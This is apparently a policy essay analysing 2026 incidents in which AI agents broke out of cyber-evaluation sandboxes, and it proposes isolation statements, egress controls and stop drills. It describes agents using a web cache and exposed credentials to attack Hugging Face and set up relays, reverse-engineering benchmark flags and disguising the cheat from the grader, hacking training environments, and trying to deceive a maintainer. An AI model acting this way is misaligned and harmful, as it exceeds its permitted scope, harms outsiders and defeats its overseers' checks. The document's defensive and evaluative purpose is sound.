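In explaining why it chose these benchmarks, Anthropic said that the Hugging Face incident had occurred during an evaluation of CyberGym, while OpenAI says that it was ExploitGym. The discrepancy shows how hard it can be to match a system card with an incident. If a leading developer can name the wrong benchmark, an outside reader has little chance of identifying the right environment, because neither company publishes an identifier for it.

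The break-ins that Anthropic found in July all came from Irregular's scenarios, and Anthropic's post does not connect them with either benchmark. They are therefore not evidence against what the Mythos 5 card reported about those benchmarks.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, separates the incidents in the misconfigured third-party environment from the one at AISI, where the internet access was deliberate. In both environments, the models were intentionally running without cyber safeguards. A system card that made only the usual remark that a model ran without safeguards would have been correct about both, but readers could not have learned from it that one environment was meant to be closed and the other open.

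The absence of a known incident also does not confirm a card's claims. Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August, as The Next Web noted, so for about seven months that environment's record would have shown no incident. "None established" in the tables above therefore does not rule out an undiscovered incident.

### Faults that change a score

Developers do disclose mistakes in their test environments. OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 reported that one of its test environments had been misconfigured. The September 2026 card contains several more examples, most of them unrelated to containment. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on a health benchmark because of a misconfiguration. It also retired a biology test, partly because some versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from the name of an environment setting.

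The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests on Zero Energy, a new range built without a deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, but a setup error had given the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The error makes the result less impressive, but nothing indicates that it let the agent reach anything outside the range.

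Most of these faults could distort a result. An evaluator who leaves one out risks publishing a wrong number, and someone who repeats the test may notice. But an open connection that the agent never uses doesn't change the score. Even when the agent does use one, the score may look normal, and the evaluator can correct it without explaining what the agent connected to. So the ordinary incentives to get a benchmark right do little to make evaluators report isolation failures in a system card.

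The biology example also shows that the same environment can leak information in as well as out. Information about the answers reached the model through a setting that nobody had thought of as a channel. The evaluators found this leak by reading transcripts, which is also how Anthropic found its open connections.

### Why developers say little

OpenAI most plainly cites security as its reason for withholding details. Both cards describe their chapters on safeguards as public summaries of an internal report, which contains details "not suitable for public disclosure", such as information that could help attackers. OpenAI also withholds the names of products in which its models have found flaws until the makers can fix them. Anthropic withheld most transcripts of its incidents for a related reason, since they could expose the organisations its models had broken into. It promised to release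 one, lightly redacted.

These are good reasons to omit some details. An attacker who knows a proxy's name and version knows which software to study, and agents at OpenAI found several previously unknown flaws in a single package service. The reasons are much weaker for other facts. For example, an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that an evaluator tried and failed to reach the internet from a sandbox on a certain date.

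Length probably plays a part too. The July card runs to about 80 pages and covers health advice, bias and image recognition as well as hacking. It may have seemed reasonable to assume that few readers wanted a description of the network. That assumption is harder to defend after July 2026 for tests in which a developer removes a model's safeguards and asks it to attack something.

When an evaluation company supplies the test environment, the developer may have no right to publish the details, and may not have them. These environments are the company's product, and several competing developers may use the same ones. Confidentiality can also delay news of a failure, as when Irregular waited for its customers to comment publicly before it published its own account.

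An outside reviewer can see material that a developer does not want to publish. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its cyber incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators. A review on these terms could support the grade "independently checked" if it covered the environments as well as the models' behaviour.

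METR's separate review of Anthropic's risk report, published in October 2026, shows why this kind of access matters. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. This finding concerns monitoring at one company and is not direct evidence about any sandbox, but it is a reason not to assume that details missing from a system card would be reassuring.

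## Isolation, realism and what the test measures

An outside reviewer who finds an open internet connection still has to work out whether it was a mistake. AISI opened one on purpose in July 2026 and said that open internet access and disabled classifiers had been common practice in tests of frontier models. Evaluators had a serious argument for this practice, but that argument justifies much less access than AISI's agents had.

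### The argument for internet access

The argument has three premises:

1. Real attackers use the internet.
2. An agent that can't use it may score lower than it would in an attacker's hands.
3. Developers and governments rely on the score, so a score that is too low can lead to safeguards that are too weak.

Evaluators should therefore give the agent internet access.

Attackers use the internet to download tools, read manuals and look up known flaws. They also use it to rent servers, open accounts and write to a company's staff under false names. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. That only requires receiving files, but the connection also allowed the agents to open accounts and send messages to strangers.

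AISI's stated aim was also to find a model's maximum capability, which is different from realism. Many real companies have security staff who might notice an intruder, and a range without them is less realistic but better shows the most a model could do. This aim justifies giving an agent every tool it might need, but not letting it approach people outside the range, since deceiving a stranger shows little about how well the agent can break into the simulated network.

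Evaluators could measure how much a sealed test understates ability by running the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with a few standard tools and once with a large offline collection of tools and manuals. In its summary of the incident, AISI explains why it allowed internet access but doesn't estimate how much that access raises scores.

A score that is too low matters most near a threshold. OpenAI's risk framework requires stronger safeguards at higher levels of cyber capability, so a small error could put a borderline model in the wrong level but would make no difference for a model far from the threshold. Governments also act on these results. After AISI's range test in December, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

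Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires the benefit of access to exceed the risk. Let V be the value of the more accurate score, n the number of runs, p the chance that a run harms an outsider, and L the size of that harm. Open access is worthwhile only if

V > npL

With a model that can barely use a command line, p is close to zero. A stronger model is more likely to reach an outsider and can do more damage, so p and L both rise. If each grows tenfold, the expected harm grows a hundredfold. V may also rise, since an accurate score is worth more when the model is more dangerous, but the same policy stays sensible only if V rises as fast as the expected harm.

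This is roughly what happened at AISI, which admits that it did not revisit the trade-off quickly enough as models improved, though it may have been right about the earlier models. The inequality also leaves out who bears the risk. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in a test.

V is also easy to overestimate if an open network is compared only with a sealed one. An evaluator can also allow a restricted connection, so V should be the gain from an open network over the best restricted connection.

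### Approved sites, stored copies and simulated services

AISI is now building finer network controls into its ranges, which it hopes will preserve the realism it needs. There are three main ways to do this:

| Option | What it preserves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved sites | Current tools and documentation | The agent writes to a permitted site that accepts accounts or uploads |
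| Stored copies of sites | Pages and files that an attacker would read | Useful material is missing, or the store can fetch live pages |
| Simulated services | The chance to open accounts, send messages and attack outsiders | The agent notices the simulation, or a real service remains reachable |

The simplest gate is a list of approved sites. OpenAI says in its technical report that it is restricting its research clusters to a small set of approved destinations. But a list of addresses does not control what an agent does at each one. Mythos 5 proposed its malicious code on GitHub and, in a different test, published a malicious package on the Python Package Index. An evaluator might well approve both sites because programmers get so many tools from them. The gate therefore has to allow downloads and block uploads. To do that, it has to interpret requests as well as read addresses, which makes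 it more complex and harder to verify.

Stored copies avoid this problem if the store cannot contact the original sites during the test. OpenAI's web cache could contact them. In May, agents in a research workload unrelated to the July attack used the cache as an internet connection to write to Hugging Face with credentials that other people had exposed. They then set up a relay there to reach other sites.

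An agent limited to a closed store can't get a page that nobody saved. An evaluator can record the failed requests, add the useful pages and run the test again. If the score doesn't change, the missing pages probably weren't holding the agent back. A closed store seems the best of the three options for tests where agents mainly need tools and manuals.

Simulated services take more work, but they let evaluators answer questions that they can't answer with the other options. For example, an evaluator can test whether an agent would deceive a software maintainer by giving it a fictional maintainer, as AISI did in its later test of GPT-6 Astra.

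A copy of a real system can provide some of the same realism. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several models to look for faults in a staging copy of its own research platform, used for trying out changes. They found several, including a previously unknown misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. These faults were realistic because nobody had planted them. But AISI's engineers worked alongside the models, so the exercise did not measure what an agent could do alone. A staging system may also be connected to live ones, which the evaluator would have to check.

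### How weak isolation spoils the score

An agent with more access may find the answers, and then its score no longer measures the ability under test. This weakens the argument for internet access, which depends on the assumption that more access makes a score more accurate.

Let s be the share of tasks that an agent could solve by the intended method with every tool it needs. Let u be the share of those that it fails because the sandbox lacks something. Of all the tasks it does not solve by the intended method, let c be the share for which it gets the answer another way. The measured score is

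m = s(1 − u) + [1 − s(1 − u)]c

These made-up cases all produce nearly the same score:

| Real ability (s) | Lost to missing tools (u) | Answers obtained another way (c) | Score (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 67% | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| 50% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 60% | 10% | 13% | 60% |

Tight isolation can raise u, and loose isolation can raise c. The score alone does not show whether either has happened.

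An inflated score can hide progress between models, even though it may seem the safer mistake because it encourages stronger safeguards. Suppose a model can solve 50% of the tasks on its own but scores 60% because it gets some answers through a gap in the sandbox. The evaluator closes the gap before testing the next model, which can solve 60% of the tasks and scores 60%. The scores are the same even though the second model is more capable.

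#### Five kinds of contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when a model gets information about the answers other than through the ability the score is supposed to measure. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types according to which remedies fail to prevent it. Four occur in training, when the data contains the test questions, the documents they came from, later news of the correct outcome, or so many similar questions that the model only has to recognise a pattern. Keeping the questions private prevents only the first.

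With the fifth type, "acquired" contamination, the model gets the answer during the test. It has three levels:

- **Environmental:** the answer is already in the environment, for example in a project's version history.
- **Retrieval:** the agent finds the answer on the web.
- **Adversarial:** the agent breaks through the isolation to reach it.

Network isolation is the main defence against retrieval, but it doesn't stop an agent from retrieving an answer that is already inside the test environment. At the adversarial level, isolation has by definition failed.

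OpenAI found an example in its training records. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, which was in a separate environment where the agent could only try inputs and observe the results. The agent broke into that environment and copied the original. The grader gave it full credit, so training rewarded the break-in as though it were good programming.

Acquired contamination depends on what happened in a particular run, so a benchmark's creators cannot promise that it is absent. Whoever publishes the score has to report how the run was isolated. Angulo and colleagues do not count a prompt telling the model not to look for answers as a control, because a test's integrity "cannot rest on the compliance of the system under test". They conclude that a declared constraint is not enough to protect scores, which is also true of containment.

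They also had two outside readers check how published evaluations report these matters. In 21 of the 38 documents, the model could have obtained answers through some channel. Only one of the 21 clearly stated any relevant control, such as a network restriction or a review of transcripts. None of the nine system cards in this group did, although four touched on the subject. The readers often disagreed about whether a document clearly stated a control, and other ways of settling their disagreements would put the share that did anywhere from 0% to 45%.

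#### Answers without a breach

Stronger isolation would not have protected ExploitGym completely. According to METR, agents worked out within four hours how the benchmark generates its flags, which let them produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the target. Angulo and colleagues point out that agents could do this without breaching any boundary, because the method can be recovered from the benchmark's published code.

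Isolation still affected how far the cheat spread. The agents shared it on a message board that should not have existed, and some of them were already online. If they had been isolated from one another, each agent would have had to work out the cheat itself. The more direct remedy is to generate a random flag for each run and keep it only with the target and the grader, so that agents cannot find it in published code.

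The agents spent most of their later effort making the cheat look legitimate. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check how they had obtained the flag. METR understood that OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the flags would have passed. Nobody has established whether this affected a published score.

The motive for the attack on Hugging Face is still disputed. OpenAI's first statement described an attempt to obtain test solutions, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. The remedy depends on the motive, because better isolation keeps agents away from solutions, while a grader that is easy to fool needs a better design.

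The message board also affected honest work, because many agents used it in its first hours to collaborate on valid solutions. A correct solution from one of those runs shows what a group of agents can do, but the benchmark is supposed to measure one agent working alone. The agents showed a great deal of hacking ability in July, but much of it was in attacks the score does not count.

### Tasks that nobody has solved

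Most of the tasks discussed on the message board may have had no solution. The 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved accounted for 93% of those discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Even if agents discussed every one of the 198 unsolved tasks, they can have discussed only about 15 of the other 700.

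Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. METR calls a task impossible if no attack on the target can succeed through the flaw that the task specifies. ExploitGym was not meant to include such tasks, but it is often hard to tell whether a flaw can be exploited. Hard tasks also keep agents working longer, which gives them more time to find a message board, so the factor of 47 does not measure the effect of impossibility alone. But METR found that the agents that first looked for a way to cheat through the package service usually had impossible tasks.

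Isolation can make a task impossible. The spreadsheet task that led an agent to try OpenAI's package service on May 8 would have been reasonable with internet access. An evaluator who further restricts a network therefore has to check that the tasks can still be done.

A missing feature can have the same effect. In another of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a simulated social media site that had no option to set one. The agent took administrator control of its machine and changed the time anyway, and training rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run that helped produce the main model in the July attack.

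The best way to check that a task is solvable is to have a person or a script get the flag with a known solution in the finished sandbox, using the same tools and network access the agent will have. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. The checks also have to cover the wording of the prompt, since a mistake in AISI's July prompt made some agents think they could not succeed within the scope. An agent that believes this has the same reason to look outside the scope as one whose task really is impossible.

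Some tasks have no known solution because finding one is the point of the test. Dropping them would remove the tasks most likely to distinguish the next model from the current one. Evaluators could instead report them separately, run them under the strictest isolation, and let the agent stop without penalty if it concludes there is no solution.

Solvable tasks reduce the temptation to leave the scope, but, as some of AISI's July runs showed, they do not contain an agent.

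### The December 2026 range test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to test whether a model could find its own way into a company network that had gone through a security design review. AISI had planted no route into the range, Zero Energy, so it could not confirm beforehand that the range was solvable.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so an evaluator who discarded every task it could not solve would have discarded this one. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newer models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra needed as little as 5 hours and 18 minutes, at an estimated computing cost of $50, according to Thesis9.

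The set-up error that gave the models extra access at the start changes what the result measures. Twelve successes in twelve runs put the 95% lower bound on the success rate at about 78% (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78), but only for a model that starts with the extra access. AISI would have to repeat the test from the intended starting point to find out how much the error mattered. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed, the comparison between the models is more reliable than the success rate.

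The error also shows why evaluators should test the boundaries inside a range. These determine how much of the attack the agent has to carry out, while the outer boundary protects people outside the test. Before the first run, an evaluator can log in with the agent's starting account and try to open systems that account should not yet be able to reach. This check could have exposed the extra access.

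The range had no security team watching for intruders, and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do than of what an ordinary user could make them do to a real company.

### What to tell the agent

The simplest reason to tell agents the truth is that false statements about internet access made some of them treat real companies as part of an exercise. The main objection is that models may hide an ability or behave better than usual when they know they are being tested.

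The objection is stronger for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. In a test of behaviour, the evaluator wants to know what the agent would do if the consequences were real. In a test of ability, the prompt usually makes it obvious that the agent is in an exercise. The agent might still underperform on purpose, but a false statement about the network would not prevent that.

Mistaking a real person for a simulated one is much worse than the reverse, because the agent may harm a real person, whereas treating a simulated person as real at worst produces a misleading measurement. AISI could not say with certainty when its agents had understood that they were acting in the real world. Evaluators should therefore never encourage an agent to believe that everything it can reach is simulated unless they have shown that it is.

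A prompt can be honest without revealing which behaviour is under test. For example, it could include this instruction: "Only the systems at these addresses are part of the exercise. Treat anything else you can reach as real, and leave it alone."

Being honest with agents about grading is harder. If OpenAI had told its agents that the grader did not check how they got the flag, the agents would have had less reason to attack Hugging Face, but many might have submitted the flags they had calculated. OpenAI would have done better to build that check and describe it accurately. Agents with impossible tasks might still have tried to fool it, so they would also have needed permission to give up.

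For tests of behaviour, the evaluator can use simulated services without saying whether they are real. Some models will guess, as GPT-6 Astra usually did in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated challenges, which makes their good behaviour hard to interpret. But a wrong guess in a fully simulated environment harms only the measurement.

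## What evaluators should be required to show

Before a test begins, the evaluator decides which connections to open, which safeguards to remove and how much to check. If the agent then gets out, the cost may fall on people who took no part in those decisions. This is the basis of an argument for making evaluators produce evidence of containment:

1. Tests of dangerous capabilities can harm people and organisations outside the test.
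2. Those outsiders cannot consent to the risk or check how well the evaluator has contained it.
3. Evaluators' statements about containment have proved unreliable.
4. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on people who can neither consent nor check should be able to show that they have controlled it.

Evaluators should therefore have to show, before a test starts, what keeps the agent away from outsiders and that it works.

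### Whether the premises hold

The events of 2026 show that the first premise holds for some tests. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and OpenAI reported that the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. Nobody knows how common such harm is. CyberScoop wrote that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, but this is a guess about undiscovered cases.

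The premise is false for tests in which the model only answers written questions, because it cannot act on anything. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, limits its guidance to higher-risk tests. In these, the agent can run code or has tools, credentials or network access, or someone has reduced the model's safeguards. A duty to produce evidence could apply to the same tests.

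Companies can consent to attacks on their systems, and they regularly hire specialists to carry them out. But an evaluator cannot ask everyone an agent might reach, because nobody knows in advance who that will be. Lu points out that the harm can fall on organisations that do not train, evaluate or host the model. These organisations cannot inspect the sandbox and may not notice an intrusion. Neither of the two that Anthropic managed to contact in July had noticed one.

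These tests benefit outsiders, because a developer that knows what its model can do is more likely to release it with suitable safeguards. That is a good reason to keep testing, but it doesn't excuse leaving a connection unchecked, since the evaluator can usually get the same result without putting outsiders at risk.

The third premise is easy to overstate, because the public has heard about the statements that failed and nobody has counted the ones that were true. Most tests that developers describe as offline may well be offline. The argument requires only that a reader cannot tell which ones are. Even the people who made the failed statements in 2026 seem to have believed them. Outsiders can also find faults that insiders miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of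 the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Someone could accept all this and still reject the fourth premise because they think evaluators only need to pay for the harm they cause. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, complain that talk of losing control of AI has sidelined "tried-and-tested corporate liability". Liability gives evaluators a reason to be careful, but victims can't make a claim until they discover the harm and identify who caused it. A court would also struggle to decide whether an evaluator had been careful if the evaluator had kept no records.

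The argument does not specify who should receive the evidence. Airline passengers rely on an inspector to read the maintenance records, and outsiders could similarly rely on a regulator or auditor.

### Nine guarantees and the evidence for each

An evaluator could offer nine guarantees, each needing its own evidence. "Default-deny egress" means the network blocks all outgoing traffic except what a list permits.

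| Guarantee | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A written scope | A dated document that the developer and the tester have both signed, and a prompt that matches it |
| A full list of channels | The list, a search for omissions by someone who did not write it, and network records with no traffic on unlisted routes |
| Default-deny egress | The rules in force, and logs of connections they dropped |
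| Controls the agent cannot modify | A list of every account that can change them, and failed attempts to change them from inside the sandbox |
| Negative tests before each run | Logs from both ends of each forbidden attempt, with the time and the configuration |
| Records kept outside the sandbox | A second copy on a machine that the agent cannot reach |
| A tested way to stop every run | The date and result of a drill, including how long it took |
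| A named responsible party | That person's signature, and proof that they can stop a run |
| Notice to those harmed | A written procedure with a deadline, and an address where outsiders can report a problem |

The guarantees depend on one another. Without a written scope, nobody can tell which connections a negative test should try, and the default-deny rule may cover only one of two connections if there is no full list of channels.

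Much of this is already official advice. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, and a monitored gateway for any necessary traffic. They also want evaluators to use infrastructure only once where they can, which would keep one agent's files from reaching the next. They advise designing on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations". An evaluator who follows this advice cannot excuse a known fault by saying that an agent probably won't find it.

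#### Stopping a run

Evaluators should test a stop command with a drill because work may continue after the agent ends. Lu describes a program that waits for a regular signal from the agent and starts a task when the signal stops. Stopping the agent would start that task, so the evaluator has to disable it first. A realistic drill would include a harmless version of such a program, a scheduled task, and work delegated to another agent. After giving the stop command, the evaluator would check that nothing is still running and that the agent's credentials no longer work. ASD recommends short-lived credentials partly because operators can revoke them quickly.

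The drill should also measure how long the response takes. The agents in the Hugging Face attack took about 17,600 actions in 60 hours. At that rate, a one-hour response would leave time for about 290 more. Lu warns that a shutdown may not undo a change to another organisation's system or recall information that has left.

The drill should begin with a planted violation, because a stop command is useless if nobody gives it. OpenAI's staff received an alert on June 27 but let the run continue. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that the leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, CyberScoop reported. The US agencies caution against relying on such monitors alone. A planted violation shows whether the monitor detects it, whether a person gets the alert and whether that person acts.

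#### A responsible person

A misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and Irregular is less likely if one person is clearly responsible for the network. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.)

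An evaluator does not have to wait for that work. The contract can state who tests the network, and one person can sign for the result. A signature from a junior engineer who cannot delay the test is worth little. According to CyberScoop, the US agencies want executives, once briefed on the risks, to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart work.

#### Notice

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the US guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do recommend coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But the guidance is voluntary, so victims have no right to any of this.

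Even business partners may wait days to hear about an incident. According to OpenAI, AISI contained its incident on July 28 and told OpenAI on August 3. An evaluator needs some time to establish the facts, but it can send a first notice with little more than the affected system and the time of the activity.

Victims may also need help investigating an attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* notes that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the attack commands and files the company submitted, because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The evaluator could have saved Hugging Face some of that effort by supplying its records of what the agents did and which credentials they used.

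Some faults should be reported even though they harm nobody. The US agencies define a "control incident" as an incident in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits, and a "near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An open connection that no agent used would probably count as a near-miss. There is no victim to notify, but the contractor's other customers would want to know about it.

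### A one-page isolation statement

The statement below is for an invented test. Northgate, a fictional evaluation company, gives a new model called K a capture-the-flag task against one simulated server.

| Item | Northgate's statement |
|---|---|
| Test | 400 runs of up to 20 hours each, 100 at a time, beginning on 15 March. The developer has switched off K's misuse classifiers. |
| Scope | The agent may attack server T and download from package store P. Everything else is out of scope. The prompt gives the same limits and tells the agent to treat any other system as real. |
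| Channels | Command line, name lookup, package store, harness connection and the host beneath the virtual machine. On 10 March a second engineer looked for others and found a shared log folder, which Northgate removed. |
| Egress | Gate G drops everything except traffic to T and P. P holds packages that Northgate loaded in advance and has no outside connection. Tools that run on the model provider's servers are off. |
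| Control of the gate | G runs on a separate machine. Two administrators can change it, and their credentials are not stored anywhere in the test network. Fifteen attempts to change it from inside the sandbox failed. |
| Negative tests | Each sandbox makes 24 forbidden attempts when it starts. The run begins only if G's log shows 24 drops and the outside receiver's log shows no arrivals. All 100 sandboxes passed a rehearsal on 12 March, and the permitted routes worked. |
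| Records | G's log and the transcripts go to a machine that the agent cannot reach. The developer receives an hourly hash of both. |
| Stopping | In a drill on 12 March, a planted violation raised an alert after 40 seconds. All 100 sandboxes and three leftover programs had stopped after four minutes. |
| Responsible person | Dana Ruiz, head of testing, can stop any run without further approval. Signed 13 March. |
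| Notice | Northgate informs the developer within one hour of finding an incident, and anyone affected within 24 hours of identifying them. |
| Not shown | Nobody has proved the virtual-machine software correct or tested for leaks through timing. Two specialists and model J, which is weaker than K, tried for five days to break out and failed. |
| Expiry | The statement lapses after any change to the environment, or when anyone publishes a serious flaw in its software. |

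The entry on what Northgate has not shown is probably the most worrying. Model J's failure is useful evidence, but Model K may succeed where J failed. Readers can also ignore the total of 9,600 forbidden attempts over 400 runs, because the script makes the same 24 attempts every time.

Irregular's open connection would have failed the start-up test. OpenAI's fault would have shown up earlier, when someone filled in the page. That person would have had to write under egress that the package service had its own internet connection, and a reader could then have asked what stopped agents from using it.

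Northgate itself wrote the page, so it remains a declaration for anyone who cannot read the logs behind it. An auditor could read the logs, and could also pick a sandbox without warning Northgate and repeat the 24 attempts in it.

### What developers and evaluators have promised

AISI made the most specific commitments. After the July incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of evaluations, and a reassessment of how it designs tests and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that it had met all three with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluation work. It described this as a first phase. These conditions are a good model because AISI set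 them before restarting, though AISI itself judged whether it had met them. Later that month, it published its view of the technical practices that AI developers most urgently need and said it would work with industry to develop them.

OpenAI's promise in August was looser, because it committed to holding a review and almost any outcome would be consistent with that. OpenAI had agreed to review scope, access and isolation with outside testers, and it added how the testers handle credentials and how they report and escalate incidents. It also planned to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers.

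Anthropic has acknowledged that it relied too heavily on the test environment as a single layer of containment. It concluded that it needed several independent controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. The developer therefore bears some of the burden, since it can add its own controls even when a contractor runs the network.

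The chief executives of both companies have also committed to embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues report that Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to this, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman followed. They recommend that such assessments examine the restrictions on a developer's internal agents and whether the agents can get past them. An assessor with that access could test a boundary directly, which the METR and Redwood Research investigators at OpenAI had no mandate to do.

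In August, Irregular was preparing a white paper on containment and running cyber evaluations securely, and OpenAI said it would take part. Because Irregular serves several developers, it is well placed to set a common standard. The white paper would help most if it specified what results customers should receive before a test, since a list of good practices would still leave them relying on Irregular's word.

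METR wants independent researchers to lead, or at least closely review, root-cause investigations of the most serious incidents. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, had already documented 44 cases in which agents at large developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, investigators would establish which safeguards were active, what drove the agent and whether its training had rewarded such behaviour. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Although this would happen only after someone had been harmed, investigators could learn which guarantee failed and whether the repair addresses the cause.

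### What governments ask for and what is binding

Official advice became much more specific during 2026. ASD (2026) responded to the OpenAI disclosure on July 24 with general recommendations for organisations adopting AI agents, such as limiting permissions and keeping ways to halt an agent. Its November guidance covers the test environment itself. Written mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests, it warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. In December, researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute produced Canadian federal recommendations on restricting agents' access and limiting the damage if something goes wrong, as Kervin (2026) reported in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*.

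The United Nations' scientific panel of 40 independent experts on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face incident on September 21. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), cites incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards as practices that already work in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. Lu is a member of the panel, so the panel's support for system-level safeguards is not fully independent of Lu's proposals.

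Tucker and colleagues object that the brief treats the incident mainly as a failure of model alignment and neglects corporate oversight. This is at least partly unfair, since the panel's press release gives the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson. But the release describes what safeguards should do without identifying who should be held responsible when they are missing, which supports the complaint about liability.

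None of this advice is binding. Three sets of rules have legal force, at least for some developers:

| Rules | Who has to follow them | Nearest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Model providers must follow the Act. They choose whether to sign the code, which is one way to show compliance. | Signatories to the code use qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. |
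| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models | They publish a framework that covers their use of third parties, and hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance. |

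None of these requirements specifically obliges a developer to prove, before a test, that the sandbox is closed.

The European code could add to the risk. It leads developers to commission more outside evaluations, and each evaluator may use its own network. The code's security commitments focus on protecting the model from theft and unauthorised access, but evaluators also have to protect the rest of the world from the model. The Act exempts some research and testing before a model reaches the market, but signatories agree to manage serious risks throughout a model's life, so it is debatable how far the rules apply to pre-release tests.

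SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face was far below that level. The law's definition of a critical safety incident also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the July agents' behavior fits that definition.

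The California law's requirement that large developers follow their own published frameworks is more promising. If a developer's framework said it would run no high-risk test without an isolation statement, that promise would become legally enforceable. In Illinois, the annual auditor might then check whether the developer had kept it. These laws bind developers, so they affect a contractor such as Irregular only indirectly. A contract can bind the contractor directly if the developer refuses to lower a model's safeguards until it has seen the test results.

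### Would disclosure help attackers?

A complete isolation statement would help an attacker and might help an agent. The agents at OpenAI had read the paper about their benchmark and used it to guess how the grader worked. A future agent that read a published list of 24 forbidden attempts would learn which routes the evaluator had thought of.

Different readers therefore need different versions. The public version could give the date of the test, the kinds of route it covered, the result and the name of whoever checked it. An auditor would also see the software versions, the addresses and the logs. Charnock and colleagues propose a rule for such reports that would also work here. The developer may remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but the outside evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether any removal affects the conclusions. Without this rule, a developer could delete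 an embarrassing result by calling it a security risk.

This answer depends on auditors whom people trust. CyberScoop reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they do not use established security companies. The critics have a good point about isolation. A network specialist needs no expertise in AI to check whether a sandbox can reach the internet, so a developer could hire one for that job and leave the study of the model's behaviour to METR.

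### Can small evaluators afford it?

Strong containment takes a lot of time and resources. AISI needed about two months after its incident to resume most evaluations, even with the National Cyber Security Centre's help. Irregular often has only two or three days for a whole evaluation. A requirement that only large developers could meet would reduce the number of independent tests, and readers would depend even more on what developers report about themselves.

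Most items on Northgate's page cost little, however. Writing down the scope, naming a responsible person and running a connection script takes perhaps a few days the first time and much less after that. A rough calculation shows when such a check is worth its price. In the runs that Anthropic searched in July, models broke into real systems six times in 141,006, so 10,000 similar runs would produce

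10,000 × 6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 0.43

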